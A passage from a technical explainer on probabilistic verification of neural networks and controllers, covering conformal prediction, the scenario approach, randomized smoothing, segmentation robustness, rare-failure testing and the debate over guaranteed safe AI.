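A new run then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. This assumes only that the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, whatever the distribution of scores.

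If y is the score and we draw 999 random points with α = 0.01, the limit for the two-neuron network is the 990th smallest value of y, typically about 1.96. Every upper bound in the earlier sections was at least the true maximum of 2. This limit is lower because it is designed so that about 1% of draws exceed it.

The probability 1 − α is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. With only 99 runs and α = 0.01, the limit is the largest score, and the chance that this particular limit really covers 99% of new runs is just 63%. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore separate the two sources of chance. If the limit is the score of rank ℓ among m, its true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. The confidence that coverage exceeds 1 − ε is

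1 − F(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of that beta distribution. For ℓ = m, this equals 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is the rule for trials without a failure.

A closed loop must have a limit that holds at every time step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and all of them must stay within their limits with probability 99%. The simplest method, a union bound, adds up the failure probabilities of the steps, so each step may fail with probability at most 0.01/100 = 0.0001. The limit at each step is then the error ranked ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9999⌉ from the smallest among n calibration trajectories. This rank must not exceed n, so at least 9,999 trajectories are required. With exactly that many, the limit at each step is the largest of the 9,999 errors.

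Scoring each run by its largest error at any step reduces the minimum number of trajectories to 99. But this gives a single limit for the whole run, determined by the step with the largest error. In 2024, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed a compromise that weights the error at each step before taking the maximum and uses part of the data to choose the weights.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach lets an engineer fit several numbers to the data at once. It draws N random points, requires a condition to hold at each of them, and solves a convex optimisation problem for the d numbers that the engineer is free to choose. With confidence 1 − δ, the solution satisfies the condition on all but a fraction ε of the distribution if

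N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

The dimension of the state does not appear in this formula.

Upper bounds of the form y ≤ a + b·x1 + c·x2 for the two-neuron network have three coefficients, so d = 3. The bound 1 + x1 is the lowest on average of those that hold everywhere. With about 12,000 random points, a linear program finds a bound close to it that holds on at least 99.9% of the square with 95% confidence. Checking a bound fixed in advance would take only 3,000 points. The formula requires more for a fitted bound because such a bound tends to fit the sample better than the rest of the square.

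Kong and colleagues used this approach to train the certificates for random systems described in the section on closed loops. They first trained a neural certificate in the ordinary way, then recomputed only the weights of its last layer with a linear program. Changing the earlier layers too would have made the problem non-convex, and the formula would no longer have applied. The linear program was essential because, in every case, ordinary training left at least one sampled state that violated a condition.

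With a million samples, the scenario method took 31 seconds for five state variables and 94 seconds for ten. The full proof for five variables took 32 hours. With confidence 1 − 10^−9, the conditions could fail on at most 0.0056% of the states with five variables and 0.013% with ten.

An uncovered region can be wide even when it takes up a tiny fraction of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube that fills 0.013% of a larger cube is 41% as wide in every direction. A trajectory could enter such a region and never reach its goal. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate's bound on the probability of success holds only if the conditions are also true inside the uncovered region, which the method does not check.

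### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every small change to an input, but it changes the classifier to do so. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced this version of it in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, no change to the image of Euclidean length less than

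r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, r is about 0.17.

The formula is easiest to check when the boundary between two labels is flat. If the boundary is a distance D away, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ). Substituting this for p gives r = D, the exact distance. A flat boundary is the worst case because a boundary of any other shape with the same p is at least as far away.

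The guarantee is probabilistic only because the verifier has to estimate p from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 4σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier but not the original network, and the smoothed classifier has to run that network many times for each image.

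### Sampled error limits in a reachability proof

Conformal limits on perception error can replace the camera in a worst-case analysis. Geng, Waite and colleagues did this in December 2025 with the regional error limits from the previous section. They split the permitted failure probability α among the regions. For each region, they score a run by its largest perception error while the state is there, and conformal prediction turns these scores into a limit. The tool Verisig then computes reachable sets, allowing every error within the current region's limit. All the limits hold during a run with probability at least 1 − α, and when they do, the state stays inside the reachable sets.

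The union bound now covers regions instead of time steps. In the Mountain Car experiment, each run has 90 steps and α is 0.05. Splitting α equally among the steps, with a separate limit for each, would require at least 1,799 calibration runs, while splitting it equally among seven regions requires at least 139. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries, giving more weight to regions that the system visits often and to early steps, whose errors have more time to grow.

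The car's position comes from a network that reads 400 × 600 pixel images. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. Their other system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser range readings. The table compares their smallest reachable sets with the smallest from Cleaveland and colleagues' time-based weights, at a 95% target.

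| System and method | Total size of reachable sets | Runs within error limits | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, using regions reduced the total size by about a fifth but took five times as long, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary has to be analysed once for each region. With only two regions, the result was much worse than the time-based method's. On the racing car, the sizes were almost the same, but the proved distance from the walls rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. Percentages slightly below 95% do not contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets.

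Most of the time spent verifying the racing car went into its steering rule, which turns fully left or fully right depending on the sign of an estimate. Whenever the estimate could have either sign, the analysis splits into branches, and Geng and colleagues merge similar ones to keep the number manageable. Raising the limit from 25 to 100 branches per step increased the analysis time from 49 to 109 hours and the proved distance from 9 to 21 centimetres. Allowing more branches did not increase the distance further.

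The blur that Geng and colleagues describe as a distribution shift is a shift only for the perception network, which was trained on sharp images. The calibration and test runs contained the same kind of blur, so the experiment does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

### Five hundred dimensions

*SCORE* applies statistics to Lyapunov functions, which are valid on a region if their largest rate of change there is negative. Instead of bounding this maximum, SCORE estimates it:

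1. Start many searches at random states. Each one climbs towards higher rates of change, with random noise added to every step.
2. Group the searches into blocks and keep the highest final rate from each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. It has a location μ, a scale s and a shape ξ, and if ξ is negative, its highest possible value is μ − s/ξ.
4. Resample the maxima many times to get an upper confidence limit on this value. Accept the certificate if the limit is negative and the fitted distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test.

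In the ten-minute test mentioned earlier, SMT solvers reached 2, 2 and 10 dimensions with three types of neural certificate. Sum-of-squares programming, which uses semidefinite programs to prove that a polynomial is never negative, reached 20 dimensions. SCORE accepted a certificate for a system with 500 dimensions at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. Part of the difference comes from the certificates, since SCORE used a quadratic form in simple functions instead of a neural network. The 500-dimensional system was also linear and did not need such methods.

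In a two-dimensional test where the area from which the system settles is known, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of that area. SCORE certified 83% at 99% confidence with the same Lyapunov function, and 37% with its own simpler function.

The confidence level depends on assumptions that the procedure cannot check. The searches must have run long enough to reach their long-term distribution, and the rate of change must have isolated peaks without flat directions. If no search comes near a narrow peak, the data will not reflect it, and the fitted distribution can still pass its test. SCORE's developers therefore call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

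High dimension also makes the estimated maximum very sensitive to errors in the shape parameter ξ. According to their theorem, ξ is −2/N for an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions. For N = 500, ξ is −0.004, which puts the estimated maximum 250 scale units above μ. If the fit returned −0.008 instead, the distance would be only 125 units, so an error of 0.004 in ξ can decide whether SCORE accepts the certificate.

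### Labels for every pixel

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. Its millions of outputs make it especially hard to verify. Hashemi and colleagues use a single score, the largest scaled deviation of any output from its predicted value, so that one conformal limit covers all the outputs. Combining separate guarantees with a union bound would need more than 8 billion runs for 99.9% coverage of the 8.3 million outputs of their network for street scenes.

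A box around the average output would be valid but loose. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, had earlier trained a small network to imitate the large one, bounded the small one and enlarged the result to cover the difference. When the changes affected many pixels, the deterministic analysis of the small network ran out of time or memory. The newer method needs no second network:

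1. Draw 4,000 changed versions of the image at random and run the network on each.
2. Take the convex hull of the outputs, which contains all their weighted averages, after compressing the outputs to a few principal directions.
3. Draw 8,000 more versions. For each output, find the closest point of the hull and record the remaining error.
4. Set a conformal limit on this error and enlarge the hull by it.

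A pixel counts as robust if its original label's lowest score in the enlarged set is higher than every other label's highest score. The table gives average times. For the first three networks, the confidence in the stated coverage is 99.7%. The HRNetV2 analysis uses the simpler box method.

| Network and images | Parameters | Outputs | Calibration runs | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
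| UNet, chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,000 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| UNet, retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,000 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

In a smaller test on a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, they drew a million new inputs to check a guarantee of 99.99%. They found that 0.0012% of the outputs fell outside the computed set, well below the permitted 0.01%. The same group develops NNV, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the probabilistic method in its competition entry is conformal.

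Hashemi and colleagues also compared the conformal box method with two versions of randomized smoothing, SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify, on HRNetV2. For changes of Euclidean length up to 0.17, SegCertify left 7% of pixels uncertified, AdaptiveCertify left 5%, and the box method left 0.06%. For changes up to 0.82, the figures were 39%, 28% and 0.08%.

This comparison makes conformal prediction look much stronger than it is. Smoothing covers every change within the radius, while the conformal guarantee covers changes drawn uniformly from the ball. A random change of length 0.82 spreads over all 6.3 million of HRNetV2's inputs and alters a typical pixel value by about a tenth of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so it understandably rarely changes a label. An attacker could instead put the whole change into a few pixels. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees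 differ and that theirs assumes a uniform distribution.

### What a sample can miss

Coverage is an average over inputs, so the failures can all occur in one region. The limit of 1.96 for the two-neuron network holds for 99% of random inputs but fails for every input with x1 above 0.98. If a control loop settled at x1 = 0.99, the output would exceed the limit at every step. Separate limits for separate regions help, but they can't provide a guarantee for each individual state, because a sample contains few or no draws near any one state.

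A change in conditions can concentrate the failures in the same way. Suppose that 1% of the calibration runs took place in fog, and that the system fails in all of those runs and no others. Its coverage is 99% over the year but zero on a foggy day. Robust conformal methods, such as one that Cauchois and colleagues published in 2024, assume a limit on the shift. In the simplest version, no event's probability changes by more than some amount η, so coverage falls by at most η. To keep 99% coverage with η = 0.5%, the engineer calibrates for 99.5%, which raises the minimum number of runs from 99 to 199. If η is 1% or more, no finite conformal bound can guarantee 99% coverage without further assumptions.

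Hashemi and colleagues expect robust conformal inference to add only modest overhead to their method, but leave it to future work. Justifying a value for η is the harder problem, because data from the old conditions contain no information about how different the new ones will be.

A runtime monitor can respond to a distribution shift without predicting it. The monitor compares incoming images or states with the calibration data and hands control to a simple fallback when they differ too much. This works well for a taxiing aircraft, which can brake, but less well for one in the air. The monitor also makes mistakes, and engineers have to estimate its error rate from separate samples.

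Feedback can cause a distribution shift even when the weather stays the same. Geng and colleagues assume that the calibration runs use the same controller as the final system. If engineers retrain the controller after a disappointing result, it visits different states, the perception errors change, and the error limits from calibration no longer apply. Repeated testing is also a problem, because engineers who test 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, should expect one to pass by luck.

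Random sampling offers almost no protection against an attacker. If the harmful changes to an image with 3,072 pixel values form a box half as wide as the permitted one in every direction, that smaller box takes up 2^−3072 of the permitted volume. No feasible number of random draws would find it, but a gradient search might do so in seconds. This may explain NNV's false proofs on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The sampling tool SobolBox labels its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

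Randomized smoothing and networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 do protect against small attacks. Slides from ANITI (2026), a research institute in Toulouse, propose such networks for segmentation. The aim is to bound how much any change of a given size, for example a Euclidean length of 0.25, can reduce the share of correctly labelled pixels. Computing the bound requires no noisy copies of the input at run time, but the Lipschitz restriction applies during training, so the method cannot certify an existing network trained without it.

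### One failure in a billion hours

The number of trials is the main obstacle to statistical guarantees against failures that could kill many people. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a software update that changes the system's behaviour would restart the count.

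Simulators can run faster than real time, but the result then applies to the simulated camera, which differs from the real one as described in the previous section. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. It draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then weights each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a sensor fault occurs once in a million hours and the system can fail only during such a fault. Engineers can then simulate the fault in every run. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they can state with 95% confidence that fewer than one fault in 1,000 leads to a failure, which means fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Without simulating the fault, they would need 3 billion hours of failure-free testing to support the same claim. The reduction depends entirely on the assumptions that the fault rate is correct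 and that nothing else causes the failure. Tests that simulate sensor faults provide no evidence about causes that nobody anticipated.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

These limits matter most for systems that could cause a catastrophe. In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that such systems should come with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their approach has three components:

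- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, but it should follow from the world model and not just from a record of successful tests. The 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to design Reluplex, and Abate, whose work on solver-checked certificates came up earlier. Their proposal is meant for highly autonomous, generally intelligent systems and for systems used in safety-critical settings.

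The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees.

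A supporter who replied under Dickson's essay agreed with most of his specific points, including that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of how hard they are. But the supporter expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful, so that ordinary testing would be too weak against them, and AI systems would be far better at mathematics. The prediction about mathematics has already come true. This makes proofs easier to produce but doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which is to their premises.

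Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. Engineers already rely on proofs about aircraft controllers, and those proofs use simplified physics. A system can also monitor its surroundings for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a safe mode. Both replies are reasonable for a controller with a dozen state variables and a known way to stop. They are weaker for an AI system that acts through people and markets, where nobody has equations to simplify and someone would first have to define a safe mode.

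The disagreement is also about history. In a comment under the reply to critics, a co-author of the proposal blames a 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, for setting the field back by decades. The paper argued that ease of verification should not dominate the design of programming languages. If the co-author is right, formal methods are rare partly because researchers neglected them, and more investment could change that. The hardness results for neural networks suggest that neglect is not the whole explanation.

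*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) uses "world model" in a newer sense, for the internal representation of the world that current AI systems may learn. Such a model could supply the missing equations, but like a learned substitute for a camera, it would have unknown errors in new situations.

Engineers can measure a learned model's errors only on samples, so a worst-case proof that uses the model would depend on a statistical assumption. In Geng and colleagues' method, for example, the reachability step holds for every error within the limits, and the 95% comes entirely from the limits. To guarantee at most one failure in a billion hours using such limits, engineers would again need billions of hours of data or further assumptions about how the errors behave.
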